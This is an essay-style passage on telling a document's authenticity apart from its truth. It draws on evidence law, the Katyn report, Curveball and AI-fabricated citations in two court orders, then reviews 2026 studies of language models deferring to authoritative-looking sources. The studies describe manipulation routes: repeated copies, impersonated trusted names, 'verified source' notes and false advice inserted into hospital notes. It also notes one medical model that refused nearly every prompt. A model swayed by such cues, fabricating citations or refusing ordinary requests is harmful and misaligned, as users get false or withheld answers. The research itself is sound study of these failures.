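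| Timing: did the author write soon after the event? | The record dates from "at or near the time" | The gap between the date of the event and the date of the record |
| Procedure: did the author follow a controlled routine? | Making such records was a regular practice | Other records in the series, published instructions, signs of review |

The party offering the record must establish knowledge, timing and regular practice, through either a witness or a certificate. The other side can keep the record out by showing that the source of the information or the way the record was prepared indicates a lack of trustworthiness. If the judge admits the record, the jury may still disbelieve it. An authentic document may therefore be inadmissible as proof of what it says, and admitting it doesn't establish that its contents are true.

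Rule 803(8) makes a similar exception for public records. According to vLex's *Public Records*, the exception is justified because officials are assumed to do their duty properly and are unlikely to remember the details without the record. It covers an office's own activities, matters that officials observed under a legal duty to report, and the findings of official investigations. In *Beech Aircraft v. Rainey* (1988, text on FindLaw), a case about a plane crash, the Supreme Court held that such findings may include conclusions and opinions if they rest on a factual investigation and are trustworthy. The court mentioned that trustworthiness can depend on how promptly the investigation took place, the investigator's skill, whether there was a hearing, and whether the investigator had a reason to favour one side.

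The exception is narrower in criminal cases. Prosecutors cannot use it for what police officers observed or to introduce an investigation's findings against the defendant, though a defendant may use such findings against the government. The state's account thus gets less credit when the state is a party to the dispute.

Rule 805 also covers statements inside statements. If a company's file records what a customer said a neighbour told him, the neighbour's statement, the customer's statement and the company's record must each qualify separately. When a government report quotes an informant, an agent should likewise assess the informant's statement separately from the report, because the government's good procedures apply only to its own statements.

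Rule 803(16), a hearsay exception, admits statements in any document from before 1998 once a party has established that the document is authentic. Unlike the business and public records rules, it has no trustworthiness clause. Richter, a law professor, has proposed extending that clause to additional exceptions in Rule 803. The jury may still reject the statements in a document admitted under Rule 803(16).

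Rule-makers are also distinguishing authenticity from reliability for evidence that AI produces. A party can already authenticate computer output with a certificate, but the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026) warned in its May report that such a certificate "does not assure reliability". Its draft Rule 707 would require a party who offers AI output without an expert to show that reliable methods produced it. A separate draft treats deepfakes as a problem of authenticity. The committee held both drafts back for further study the same month. In its notes, it suggests asking whether the system had sufficient inputs, whether anyone had validated it in similar circumstances, and whether people independent of the developer had evaluated it. An agent can ask the same questions about any document whose figures came from software.

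Courts use these rules to decide what a jury may hear. An agent has no jury to protect, so it may use a document that a court would exclude, but it should give the document less weight for the same reasons.

### The Burdenko report

In the spring of 1940 the Soviet security police, the NKVD, shot about 22,000 Polish officers and other prisoners on the orders of the Communist Party's Politburo. The NKVD buried some 4,400 of them in the Katyn forest near Smolensk. German forces captured the area in 1941 and announced in April 1943 that they had found the graves. The Red Army retook Smolensk that September, and the Soviet government appointed a commission under Nikolai Burdenko, a leading surgeon. In January 1944 the commission reported that German troops had shot the prisoners in the autumn of 1941.

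This report is authentic. A real commission signed its findings, and the Soviet government published them. The report described testimony from local witnesses, a forensic examination of 925 bodies, and papers from the dead men's pockets dated later than the spring of 1940. But before the commission arrived, Soviet security officers had spent months pressing witnesses to change their stories and preparing false papers.

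Soviet prosecutors submitted the report to the Nuremberg tribunal in February 1946. Article 21 of the tribunal's Charter required the judges to take judicial notice of official documents of the Allied governments, including those of their war crimes commissions. Judicial notice normally means that a court accepts something without proof. When Hermann Göring's lawyer asked to call witnesses about Katyn, the Soviet prosecutors objected that Article 21 had already settled the facts. The judges disagreed and let each side call three witnesses in July. Their judgment did not mention Katyn. The Soviet government admitted responsibility in 1990, and in 1992 Russia released the Politburo's order of 5 March 1940.

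The strongest reason to doubt the report is motive. If the Germans had not killed the prisoners, the Soviet government had, and that government chose the investigators and controlled the site and the witnesses. The commission's official name was a further warning, because it said the prisoners had been shot "by the German-Fascist invaders" before the commission began work. Checking competence and procedure would not have exposed the report, since the commission had full authority from its government, employed forensic specialists, and could point to an impressive record of hearings, laboratory work and signatures. Checking the timing would have raised some doubt, since even on the Soviet account more than two years had passed since the killings.

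Today, an American prosecutor could not use Rule 803(8) to introduce such a report against a defendant, because it contains the findings of an official investigation. Article 21 had no such limit, and it gave special standing to documents from the governments prosecuting the case.

But a bad motive doesn't show that a statement is false. The German government also had a strong interest in the answer, and publicised the graves in 1943 to divide the Allies. Its investigation correctly dated the killings to the spring of 1940. An agent would have had nothing left if it rejected every interested party's account, and would have contradicted itself if it assumed the opposite of each one. It would have needed evidence that neither government had arranged. Some already existed, since the prisoners' families had stopped receiving letters from them in the spring of 1940.

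### Curveball

"Curveball" was the code name of Rafid Ahmed Alwan al-Janabi, an Iraqi chemical engineer who went to Germany in 1999 and sought asylum. He told German intelligence officers that he had worked on truck-mounted laboratories for making biological weapons. The Germans passed accounts of the interviews to the US Defense Intelligence Agency, which circulated almost a hundred reports from January 2000 to September 2001. US intelligence relied heavily on them in its October 2002 assessment of Iraq's weapons. Secretary of State Colin Powell repeated the story to the UN Security Council in February 2003. The laboratories did not exist. US intelligence disowned the reports in 2004, and Janabi told the *Guardian* in 2011 that he had lied.

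Inspectors exposed the forged Niger letters of the same period by comparing them with real correspondence. Curveball's reports would have matched other American intelligence reports in every respect, because the agency had issued them on the dates they bore. Finding the fault meant asking how the authors knew what they wrote.

The American officers had authority to circulate the reports but no knowledge of the laboratories. Their material came from German officers, who had it from one man, Janabi, partly through interpreters, and would not let the Americans question him. Rule 805's method of testing each link would have shown that everything depended on Janabi. He wanted to stay in Germany, which gave him a reason to make himself valuable, and some of the events he described were several years old.

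The question about procedure is harder to answer from the reports alone. The presidential commission that examined the failure in 2005 found that the defence agency had not even tried to determine whether the informant was truthful, although its regular system of standard forms and numbered reports might have led a reader to suppose it had. Its officers saw their job as passing on information and left analysts to judge the content. An agent should therefore find out which facts a procedure checks, because a system can strictly control the wording, numbering and distribution of its reports without ever testing whether the informant was telling the truth.

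Janabi's account also conflicted with satellite pictures, which showed a wall across the path the trucks would have had to take at the site he described. Analysts assumed the Iraqis had put up a temporary structure to deceive them. They had treated one man's account as established and used it to explain away an observation that did not depend on him.

The reports may be quite reliable evidence that an informant told German officers about mobile laboratories, since the officers who wrote them were competent to record what the informant said and had a duty to do so accurately. But they are poor evidence that Iraq had such laboratories. An agent that summarises a report like this should therefore keep the words "an informant stated that".

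### Two federal court orders

In July 2025 two US federal judges withdrew decisions that contained material invented by AI. Judge Julien Neals of New Jersey had refused to dismiss a shareholder lawsuit against the drug company CorMedix. His opinion included quotations that did not appear in the cases he cited and misstated the outcomes of some of them. Judge Henry Wingate of Mississippi had temporarily blocked a state law restricting diversity programmes in public education. His order named people who were not parties to the case and quoted words that were not in the law. In letters that Senator Charles Grassley published in October, Neals said an intern had used ChatGPT for research, and Wingate said a law clerk had used Perplexity, an AI search service, to help draft the order.

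Both documents were authentic. The judges' courts had issued and entered them on the official dockets, where an agent would have been right to treat the web address as strong evidence of origin. The judges had authority to decide the cases, a duty to be accurate, and nothing to gain from a false citation. Anyone who considered only authority and motive would have trusted these documents more than almost anything else on the internet.

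Both judges wrote that the documents had gone out before their chambers completed the usual review. A full check of the citations would probably have caught the errors, but a reader outside the courthouse could not have known that the check hadn't taken place, because court orders do not normally list the steps that staff completed. An outside reader can only presume that the court followed its routine, and here that presumption was wrong.

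The reader could still have tested the content, because anyone can open an earlier case and look for the words quoted from it. Lawyers found the errors in both decisions this way. By then, lawyers in another shareholder lawsuit had already cited the CorMedix opinion to a court as authority. An agent that finds a quotation in an official document should check it against its source, even when the document comes from a court competent to decide the case, because the earlier case is the better record of its own wording.

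The use of AI did not change who was answerable for the orders. In the third article of her diplomatics series (1990), Duranti rejected a proposal to treat the designers of electronic systems as partial authors of the records people make with them. She argued that if she writes a letter using WordPerfect, WordPerfect is not its author, because software is an instrument for carrying out a person's will. On that view, the judges still authored their orders, as both of them accepted. But unlike a word processor, which does not supply the facts in a letter, the AI tools supplied some of the orders' contents. If nobody with knowledge of the cited cases checked them, the judges had the authority to issue the orders, but no one involved had the knowledge that competence also requires.

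### The presumption that a reliable and authentic record is true

According to Duranti, literate civilisations generally let readers presume that a reliable and authentic record is true. Offices could hardly work without some such presumption. For example, a bank clerk who receives a company's certificate of registration does not investigate whether the founders met and signed the papers.

The presumption rests on the fact that a controlled procedure divides the work among several people and makes each of them answerable, so a single careless or dishonest clerk is less likely to get a false statement through. But this protects only against people the institution wants to stop. When the institution wants the false statement, the people who check the record have the same instructions as the people who write it. More signatures, more witnesses and a more complete file then make the record more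 convincing without making it more likely to be true. The presumption fails for the Burdenko report for this reason, and a stricter Soviet procedure would not have improved the report. Better checks could have caught the false statements in Curveball's reports and the court orders, because the agencies and judges wanted to be right.

Many institutions have some stake in how their records read. MacNeil gives an example from the Somalia inquiry, which obtained e-mails between Canadian generals about evidence they might give it. One, a lieutenant general, mentioned "producing the King James Version of events" and wrote that "we control what is written". The inquiry valued these messages for their candour. Such e-mail is a poor record by Duranti's criteria, but the inquiry learned something from it that the formal replies might not have revealed. An informal record can be more truthful than a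 controlled one when the control serves people with something to hide, but the lack of control also lets in gossip and error.

MacNeil worked with Duranti on a project in the 1990s that recommended sending all of an organisation's e-mail through a central records system. She acknowledged that this could make people write less frankly. The project also recommended the most control for records that create or change people's rights, and the least for records in which officials give opinions and advice.

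A defender of the presumption can reply that Duranti wrote "can be presumed", which leaves room for someone to prove the opposite. Lawyers call this a rebuttable presumption. Rules 803(6) and 803(8) similarly admit a routine record unless the opponent shows a lack of trustworthiness. The Nuremberg judges read Article 21 in much the same way when they allowed evidence against the Soviet report. On this reading, someone had good grounds to rebut the presumption in the Katyn case, but the case does not show that the presumption itself is wrong.

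This reply is right about ordinary records, but it depends on somebody being willing and able to bring contrary evidence. Göring's lawyer had a client to defend, and the lawyers in the two American cases had good reason to check the judges' citations. Nobody had that role for Curveball's reports, which were secret. A search agent usually has no opponent either, so it has to look for contrary evidence itself. The institution that made a record may also hold the evidence that would rebut it. For example, the Politburo's order on the Polish prisoners stayed in a closed Soviet archive for half a century.

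It therefore seems better to vary the presumption with the issuer's stake in the particular statement. An agent can presume that a company's filing gives its registered address correctly, but it should presume nothing when the same filing denies that the company's product injured anyone. The denial may be true, but the company's orderly paperwork is little reason to believe it. An issuer's motive can also make a record more credible. The 1990 Soviet admission was more credible than the 1944 report partly because it damaged the government that made it. Rule 804 in US law applies the same idea. Under it, courts can admit a statement so harmful to its maker that a reasonable person would have made it only if they believed it.

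### Are the standards themselves only conventions?

MacNeil makes a broader objection in *Trusting Records*, arguing that the methods for judging records are human constructs that serve more as "a hedge against uncertainty" about the past than as a guarantee. Lawyers, historians and archivists reason from generalisations, such as that people remember recent events better or that officials usually do their duty, but any particular case may have features that the generalisation leaves out.

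She cites *Delgamuukw v. British Columbia*, a Canadian land dispute in which the trial judge excluded Aboriginal peoples' oral histories, or gave them no weight, because he regarded them as hearsay and inherently unreliable. In 1997 the Supreme Court of Canada overturned the decision and held that courts must adapt the rules of evidence to give such histories due weight. For many Aboriginal nations these histories were the only record of their past, so the earlier approach would have left them with almost no evidence to offer against a government that had written records.

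In *Trusting Records in a Postmodern World*, MacNeil traces archivists' standards to seventeenth-century ideas about probability, especially those of the philosopher John Locke. Locke advised readers of testimony to consider the number of witnesses, their integrity and skill, the consistency of their accounts, and any contrary testimony. Lawyers and historians turned such advice into rules, which archivists then adopted. MacNeil also argues that requiring a signature can be a way to silence questions, because the office can point to the writer's declaration that the record is adequate instead of checking further.

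MacNeil's *Contemporary Archival Diplomatics as a Method of Inquiry* describes how the InterPARES researchers built a model of an authentic electronic record and then studied real computer systems to test it. Many systems did not fit, but the researchers kept the model and changed their criteria for choosing which systems to study. The model had started as a description of what records are like and became a standard for what they ought to be like. An agent with a fixed checklist could go wrong in the same way by marking down every source that doesn't resemble a Western government file.

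MacNeil accepts that societies need reliable records to hold officials to account, and that people can establish provisional truths good enough to act on. She does not conclude that all accounts are equally good, and her practical advice is to keep revising the standards. Her argument is a good reason not to treat a record's failure on one of the four questions as proof that it is false, since an oral history may be accurate without a date, a form or a signature, but it is no reason to stop asking who knew the fact and what they stood to gain. Those questions apply to an oral history as well as to a ministry's file, and asking about motive would have exposed a record that satisfied every official convention.

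### What a false official record still proves

Duranti's 1990 article begins with a joke by Charles II of England. When the Earl of Rochester wrote a mock epitaph for the living king, Charles replied that it was very true, "for my words are my own, and my actions are my ministers'". Every act done in the king's name was legally his, which is why it took effect. But historians have found that he didn't know about many of these acts and openly opposed others.

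Duranti uses the story to separate juridical truth from historical truth. She describes a document as a juridical fact that is about historical facts. Its formal elements show what happened in law: which authority acted, through whom, and towards whom. Its message describes events, and a reader has to interpret and test it to learn whether those events took place. She does not rank one kind of truth above the other, but she warns against inferring either directly from the other.

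An authentic official record therefore proves that the authority made the statement, usually on the date the record bears, even when the statement is false. The Burdenko report is excellent evidence of what the Soviet government wanted the world to believe in January 1944. Curveball's reports show what information American analysts had before the Iraq War. US evidence law makes the same distinction by treating a statement as hearsay only when a party offers it to prove that what it asserts is true. A lawyer can offer a letter just to show that a company issued a warning, whether or not the warning was accurate.

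Some official statements also bring about the fact they state. Judge Wingate's order blocked the Mississippi law because he had the authority to block it, and the errors in his reasoning did not by themselves cancel the order. For statements of this kind, such as the grant of a patent or the appointment of an official, authenticity and authority are nearly enough to establish the fact, unless the issuer later revokes the act. But the order also described what the law said, and that description was wrong. An agent can therefore accept "the court blocks the law" from an authentic order, but it has to check "the law contains these words" against the law.

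Duranti distinguishes the author of a document, in whose name it is issued, from the writer, who is responsible for its wording. A third person may countersign, but in many documents the countersigner vouches only that the staff followed the procedure and that the form is complete, and takes no responsibility for the content. So when a certificate has two signatures, only one of the signers may be vouching for the facts. An authority's statement also doesn't prove what the person at its head knew or believed. A letter in a minister's name shows that the ministry took a position, but whether the minister had read it is a historical question, as it was with Charles II.

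## How language models respond to official-looking sources

An agent that reads a ministry's letter could believe it simply because a ministry wrote it, instead of asking whether the ministry knew the facts and had any reason to misstate them. In 2026 several research groups tested how far language models do this. Most of the groups gave a model some text, changed the source named on it, and measured how much the model's answer changed.

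### Conflicting facts from invented sources

Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, tried to isolate the effect of a source's type. They used fictional sources and facts because a real newspaper has a political reputation and a model may already know a real fact from its training. They took 373 fictional people, buildings, organisations and other entities from an existing dataset and changed one detail at a time, such as a date of birth or a headquarters. This produced 7,440 pairs of conflicting but equally plausible descriptions. They attributed the descriptions to invented newspapers, private individuals, social media users and government agencies, such as the civil registry of a fictional town.

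In January 2026 they reported results for 13 open-weight models, meaning models that anyone can download and run. Each prompt showed a model two tables that disagreed, asked about the disputed detail and offered two answers, A and B. The researchers recorded the probability that the model gave to each letter, first without sources and then with them. The source preference (SP) for a pair is the difference:

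SP = P(A, with sources) − P(A, without sources)

Suppose a model gives answer A a probability of 50 per cent when neither table has a source. If this rises to 62 per cent when table A comes from a government agency and table B from a social media user, the preference for the agency is 12 percentage points. Subtracting the first probability removes any leaning towards A that the model had for other reasons. Schuster and colleagues averaged this difference over all the pairs and ran each prompt in both orders, since a model may favour an answer because of its position. They use "preference" to mean only this shift in probability, and explicitly avoid saying that models have preferences of their own.

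Every model favoured a statement with a source over one marked "No source available". Overall, the models ranked government first, newspapers second, and individuals last, whether they were named people or social media accounts. Eleven of the 13 models placed both kinds of institution above both kinds of individual. Models also favoured newspapers with larger circulations and accounts with more followers, but a person's age, gender or academic title made little difference.

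Many of these questions can't be settled from two unsupported tables, so the researchers repeated the test with a third answer, "Can't be answered". Seven of the 13 models gave this answer a probability below 4 per cent, while three of the four Qwen2.5 models and the largest Llama model gave it roughly 30 to 60 per cent. Naming the sources barely changed this probability in most models.

Asking a model which source it finds more credible is a poor way to predict what it will do. Schuster and colleagues compared models' stated preferences with their behaviour in 195 cases. The stated preference pointed the same way as the behaviour but was significantly stronger in 139 cases, and it pointed the opposite way in 38.

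### What repetition does to the ranking

The preference for government sources was easy to reverse. The researchers tested one table from a government agency against the same claim from social media, presented in three ways.

| Social media side | Average shift caused, in percentage points | Side the models then favoured |
|---|---|---|
| Two users, each with a copy of the table | 33.9 | Social media |
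| The same two users, named above a single table | 6.2 | Government |
| One user, with the same table twice | 30.0 | Social media |

When the text appeared only once, having a second person vouch for the claim had little effect. Repeating the text from the same person, which normally adds no evidence, had nearly as much effect as adding a second copy from a second person. The models were therefore responding mostly to the amount of text. This matters for search agents because a search can easily return the same post or press release from several websites.

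Schuster and colleagues warned models to assess the sources' credibility and not to let simple repetition influence their choice. The warning reduced the effect, but in most cases not enough to restore the original ranking.

Fine-tuning, which is further training of a finished model, worked better. The researchers used two copies of a small model, Gemma-3-4B, and kept one fixed as a teacher. The other copy, the student, received two versions of each conflict, one with a repeated table and one without. Training pushed the student's answers to both versions towards the teacher's answer to the version without repetition, with four times as much weight on the repeated version. The training examples used only newspapers and private individuals as sources, while the test used government agencies and social media accounts.

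The researchers combined this training with a prompt to consider credibility. When a government source faced a repeated claim with no source, the effect of repetition fell by 79.2 per cent, from 45.9 to 9.55 points. The student kept 72.5 per cent of the original preference for government sources. When the repeated claim came from social media, the effect fell by 78.3 per cent.

This training made the model more consistent, which is useful against someone who floods the web with copies of a statement. But it could not teach the model which source was right, because the entities were fictional and neither version was true. A model that has learned to discount a second copy of a statement may also discount an independent source that makes the same claim.

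### False advice in hospital notes

In a February 2026 paper in *The Lancet Digital Health*, Mahmud Omar and colleagues at the Icahn School of Medicine at Mount Sinai tested how language models respond to claims that do have a right answer. According to Mount Sinai's *Can Medical AI Lie?*, they used three kinds of material: real hospital discharge summaries, each with one false recommendation inserted; common health myths from Reddit; and 300 short clinical cases that physicians wrote. One altered summary advised patients with bleeding from an inflamed oesophagus to drink cold milk, and several models accepted the advice.

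Reports differ on the size of the study. HealthExec's *Large-language AI models aren’t immune to medical misinformation* gives 20 models and more than 3.4 million prompts, while Mount Sinai's announcement gives nine models and more than a million prompts. Reuters' *Medical misinformation more likely to fool AI if source appears legitimate* (2026) reports the researchers' finding that the models accepted about 32 per cent of the false information overall. Girish Nadkarni, Mount Sinai's chief AI officer, who co-led the study, told Reuters that the rate was almost 47 per cent for hospital notes and 9 per cent for Reddit posts.

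Models varied widely in how often they accepted false claims. Dennstädt reports in *Medical False Statements* that GPT-4o accepted 10.6 per cent of them and a small Gemma model accepted over 60 per cent. MediPhi, a medical model, accepted none, but only because it refused to answer almost every prompt. Every prompt contained misinformation, so these rates don't measure how often a model would have rejected sound advice.

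The gap between 47 and 9 per cent reflects differences in the claims as well as in the source. The researchers made up the false recommendations in the hospital notes, whereas the Reddit claims were common myths, and models may have been trained on text that corrects them. A second part of the experiment gives cleaner evidence because it presented each claim once in neutral wording and ten times with a faulty argument attached. Adding that many people supported the claim made models less likely to accept it, by almost 20 percentage points on average, while adding that an experienced senior clinician endorsed it made them more likely to accept it.

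Strictly speaking, the altered summaries were not authentic, since the researchers changed them after the hospital had written them. But a model that receives only the text can't detect this, and a summary containing a doctor's own mistake would look the same. The experiment is therefore a fair imitation of a source that is authentic but false. Like the police report on a fight, a discharge summary is better evidence for some statements, such as what the hospital did for the patient, than for others, such as whether cold milk helps a bleeding oesophagus.

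### Hidden preferences in search agents

Agents also decide which documents a user gets to see. *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (Khan, Amani and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on choosing between news stories, research papers and online sellers. In the controlled tests, the items had the same meaning and only the source's name differed. The larger models in particular had strong preferences, which tended to be similar across models.

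The researchers then used real coverage of 3,855 news events, with one article each from a left-leaning, a centrist and a right-leaning outlet. The models' choices changed when the researchers hid the outlets' names or swapped them between articles. The models chose right-leaning articles more often when those articles carried the name of a left-leaning or centrist outlet. Instructing the models not to favour any source had little effect and sometimes increased the skew. Prompts that named a specific criterion did work. GPT-4.1-Nano chose the cheapest seller 70 per cent of the time when told to prioritise price, up from 48 per cent. Telling an agent what to check in a document may therefore be more effective than telling it to be impartial.

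Some of these preferences depended sensibly on the subject. Models chose the *New England Journal of Medicine* 96 per cent of the time for health papers but only 19 per cent of the time for computer vision papers. Others depended on how the researchers wrote the name. GPT-4.1-Nano chose Associated Press Fact Check 80 per cent of the time under its full name and 53 per cent under its X handle. Khan and colleagues warn that impersonators could exploit this. Anyone can type a trusted name above a text, so an agent that favours the name before checking where the document came from can be misled by forgeries as well as honest errors.

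The newest models in these experiments show the same pattern. *Source Preference in the Wild* (Song, Park and colleagues, October 2026) tested 12 models as search agents, including GPT-5.6-Luna, DeepSeek-v4-Flash and Gemini-3.7-Flash, which dates from August. The agents used live web searches to handle 4,822 requests for products, hotels and scholarly papers. Among results that met the same requirements and appeared at the same position in the list, every model favoured some sites and avoided others in all three areas.

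They also tested pairs in which one item met one more requirement than the other, counting only the cases where the agent chose a single item. When the worse item came from a favoured site and the better one from a site the agent tended to avoid, the agent chose the worse item a median of 68 per cent of the time across models and areas. When the sites were reversed, it chose the worse item 2 per cent of the time. They then swapped the site names on a pair of equally suitable items and confirmed that the name itself had an effect. For GPT-5.6-Luna, an item's chance of selection was 14 to 27 percentage points higher under the favoured name, depending on the area.

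Choosing a hotel is different from believing a statement, so these results are only indirect evidence about which statements models believe. Song and colleagues also showed one way such a preference can arise. They trained three small models to choose the better of two products, which were labelled with invented shop names. When one name accompanied the better product in 80 per cent of the training pairs, the models later chose that shop 70 to 75 per cent of the time between equally good products, but when the name accompanied the better product half the time, they chose it about half the time. Models may have learned to favour institutions in a similar way, if institutions' statements were usually better in their training.

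### Why a preference for institutions often helps

If institutions are more often right, a reader with no other information can reasonably favour them. Yao, Zhang and Bi (2026) tested this approach in *AuthorityBench*, using 120 yes-or-no questions about subjects such as medicine and current affairs. For each question they collected ten web pages from a deliberate mix of high- and low-authority sites, measuring authority by PageRank, which rates a site highly if other important sites link to it. Five models from the Qwen3 and Llama 3 families then answered the questions, using either all the pages or a selection.

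When given all ten pages, the models answered 51 to 58 per cent of the questions correctly, little better than guessing. When the models first scored the sites for authority from their addresses alone and kept only the top few, accuracy rose to between 63 and 77 per cent. Selecting the pages most relevant to the question lowered accuracy in four of the five models. A relevant page can still be wrong, so systems that rank pages have some reason to score the sources as well.

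Reading a page did not always help a model judge the site's authority. When Llama-3-8B scored a list of ten sites by name, its ranking had a correlation of 0.66 with PageRank, but adding text from each page lowered the correlation to 0.27. Yao and colleagues suggest that the text drew the models' attention to style. Text did help models compare two sites of similar authority.

These results support preferring institutions as a starting point, but the questions came from subjects where obscure sites often mislead, which favours the method. Yao and colleagues also acknowledge that PageRank can underrate a respected specialist blog, or an official site that few other sites link to. The right ranking can also depend on the subject. Schuster and colleagues cite a 1951 experiment in which Americans found the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer more credible on atomic submarines than the Soviet newspaper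 *Pravda*. They argue that trust in institutions is generally good, but that outside interests can capture an institution and marginalised individuals are sometimes more credible than the official account.

### Tests in which the trusted source can be wrong

The experiment with invented entities can't distinguish a model that believes everything a government agency says from one that considers whether the agency knew the facts and had a reason to misstate them. Both could favour the government's table, because they had only the agency's name to judge by. They would give different answers only if an authentic government document were wrong and the prompt contained some sign of the error.

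In *Authority Bias in Language Models*, Kumar and Chopra (2026) took trivia questions that a model had answered correctly and added a note saying that a "verified source" gave a different, wrong answer. The note overturned 45 to 88 per cent of the correct answers in seven of eight models, including GPT-5.4 and Grok-4.20; Gemini-3.1-Pro was the exception. In the five open-weight models, a hedged suggestion had the least effect and a claim that the answer was verified had the most. *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026) likewise reports that models object less to a false statement from a textbook than to one from a friend.

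The note named no document to authenticate and no author whose knowledge could be assessed, but the word "verified" was enough to replace both checks. The same wrong answer swayed most of the models less when it came from a user who claimed to be an expert. Kumar and Chopra also identified a pattern of internal activity associated with the source's endorsement. Removing it from three models cut their agreement with the wrong source by 64 to 78 percentage points but had a much smaller effect on their agreement with a wrong user. Training a model not to give in to its users may therefore leave it just as deferential to documents. The researchers did not test whether the altered models could still learn from a source that was right.

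*Authority, Truth, and Citation Bias* (Khurana, Ramana RN and Kumar, 2026) tested seven models on a benchmark that is also called AuthorityBench. It varied whether claims were true or false separately from whether their citations were real or fabricated. Adding a fabricated citation to a true claim raised the models' error rates by 3 to 22 percentage points. On false claims, fabricated citations reduced errors in the Llama, Claude and GPT models but increased them in the Gemma and Phi models. The journal's prestige had little effect.

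Simple deference can't explain these results. They may have arisen partly because many citations did not fit the claims. Half came from a different field, and the "real" citations for general knowledge were publications on other subjects. A law journal cited for a fact about a film is a real warning sign, but a model that responds by rejecting a true fact still makes an error.

*Trust, but Don't Verify* (Pradhan and Goley, 2026) came closest to testing reliability. Six models read an office message thread in which four sources gave different estimates of a figure, such as how many customers a company keeps. One source disagreed with the others and described how it had reached its estimate. In some versions its statistics were valid, and in others they were impossible, such as a margin of error dozens of times too narrow for a survey of 2,400 people. The researchers scored the source's influence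 as 0 if the model's estimate matched the average of the others and 1 if it matched the dissenting source's.

Impossible statistics added about 74 per cent as much influence as valid ones. But when reviewing the customer survey on its own, all six models identified the impossible margin at least 95 per cent of the time, though they rarely caught a subtler flaw in a marketing example. In the thread, Claude Sonnet 4.5 called the margin suspicious but still gave the source significant weight.

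Pradhan and Goley also told the models to verify the statistics, and concluded that such warnings make models more suspicious in general instead of more discerning. This describes GPT-5.4 well, since the source's influence fell by 0.19 when its figures were impossible and by 0.15 when they were valid. It fits Claude Opus 4.5 less well, since the source's influence on that model fell by 0.24 when the figures were impossible and by only 0.05 when they were valid.

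The table sets out which models each group tested and whether the favoured source could be wrong.

| Experiment | 2026 | Models | Could the favoured source be wrong? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schuster and colleagues | January | 13: Qwen2.5, OLMo-2, Llama 3.1 and 3.2, Gemma 3 | No, neither version was true |
| Khan and colleagues | February | 12: GPT-4.1 Mini and Nano, Llama 3, Phi-4, Mistral, Qwen2.5, DeepSeek-R1 distillations | Not tested, models chose between items |
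| Omar and colleagues | February | 20, including GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Gemma | Always, every claim was false |
| Yao and colleagues | March | 5: Qwen3, Llama 3 and 3.1 | Possibly, but they did not vary this |
| Pradhan and Goley | June | 6: three Claude 4.5 models, GPT-5.4, Qwen 32B, OLMo 3.1 | Yes, its statistics were valid or impossible |
| Khurana and colleagues | June | 7, including Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.4 mini and DeepSeek V3.2 | Yes, claims were true or false |
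| Kumar and Chopra | September | 8, including GPT-5.4, Grok-4.20 and Gemini-3.1-Pro | Yes, it endorsed wrong answers |
| Song and colleagues | October | 12, including GPT-5.6-Luna, Gemini-3.7-Flash and DeepSeek-v4-Flash | Partly, its item was sometimes worse |

None of these experiments varied the evidence for a document's authenticity separately from the evidence for its reliability. A test could do this by giving an agent a company's statement that its product had injured nobody. The signature would be valid in some versions and fail in others. Independently, some versions of the file would contain a sign that the company had concealed injuries. The agent would then say whether the company made the statement and whether the product injured anyone. A failed signature should mainly change the first answer, and signs of concealment should mainly change the second. The test would also need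 many statements that are both authentic and true, because otherwise an agent could score well by distrusting everything.

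## Checking whether a document has been withdrawn, replaced or was never meant as fact

A document can be authentic and written by a competent author who followed a sound procedure, yet still mislead a reader who doesn't know its status. A journal may have retracted it (formally withdrawn it from the literature), the issuer may have replaced it with a later version, or the author may have meant it as satire, fiction or a test. Retraction notices and later versions are usually published separately from the original document, so an agent can read all of an old copy without learning that it has been retracted or replaced.

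### Retracted papers in AI answers

A retracted paper is normally still authentic, and it tends to stay online. Copies on other websites may carry no mark of the retraction.

Labenbacher, Niederer and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of AI Tools in Citing Retracted Literature*, tested nine free AI tools on 15 retracted papers between June and September 2025. Ten came from the website Retraction Watch's ranking of the most-cited retracted papers, and the other five were the most recent retractions as of 23 May. The ten included Andrew Wakefield's 1998 paper in *The Lancet* suggesting a link between the MMR vaccine and autism.

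The researchers asked five questions about each paper, imitating someone exploring a new subject. They first gave only keywords and asked for an overview of the topic and for relevant articles. Then they named the paper, asked for a summary, and asked whether and why it was retracted. An overview counted as wrong if it included the retracted paper without a warning, and vague wording such as "controversial" did not count as one. They asked every question twice to see whether the answers were consistent.

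| Tool | Papers with all five answers right (of 15) | Papers in overviews without a warning (of 15) | Ratings that changed on repetition (of 75) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT 5 | 8 | 3 | 5 |
| Claude | 7 | 6 | 12 |
| ChatGPT 4 | 6 | 3 | 2 |
| Gemini | 6 | 3 | 12 |
| Perplexity | 5 | 6 | 17 |
| Microsoft Copilot | 4 | 2 | 8 |
| SciSpace | 0 | 8 | 7 |
| ScienceOS | 0 | 6 | 8 |
| Consensus | 0 | 6 | 19 |

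None of the three tools built for research, SciSpace, ScienceOS and Consensus, handled a single paper correctly throughout. Labenbacher and colleagues suggest that such tools may rely on their own fixed databases, which miss new retractions, but the experiment could not establish the cause. They analysed OpenEvidence, a tool for health professionals, separately because it covered only some of the papers. It did well on overviews but poorly at identifying retractions.

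These scores are for free versions from mid-2025, which newer models have since replaced. Fifteen papers, 13 of them medical, are also too few to separate tools with similar scores. The researchers asked "is it retracted?" only about retracted papers, so a tool that always answered yes would have been right every time.

In *AI misuse of retracted literature*, Yao, Gu and colleagues (2025) tested ChatGPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Grok 3 on 93 retracted stem cell papers. For each question, they restated a paper's conclusion and asked which study had reached it. A good answer had to identify the retracted paper and warn the user about the retraction.

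| Model | Answers based on a retracted paper (of 93) | Answers that warned of the retraction | Answers with an invented reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o | 74 | 46 | 5 |
| Grok 3 | 69 | 32 | 15 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 1 | 0 | 82 |

DeepSeek used retracted papers far less often than the other models, but this was because it failed to find papers of any kind, not because it screened out the retracted ones. When the researchers asked about 20 papers that no journal had retracted, DeepSeek identified none of them and invented a reference every time, while Grok 3 gave the correct title for 16. A better measure is the share of answers using a retracted paper that included a warning. That share was about 62 per cent for ChatGPT-4o and 46 per cent for Grok 3, while DeepSeek gave no warning in its only case. None of the three models described any of the 20 unretracted papers as retracted.

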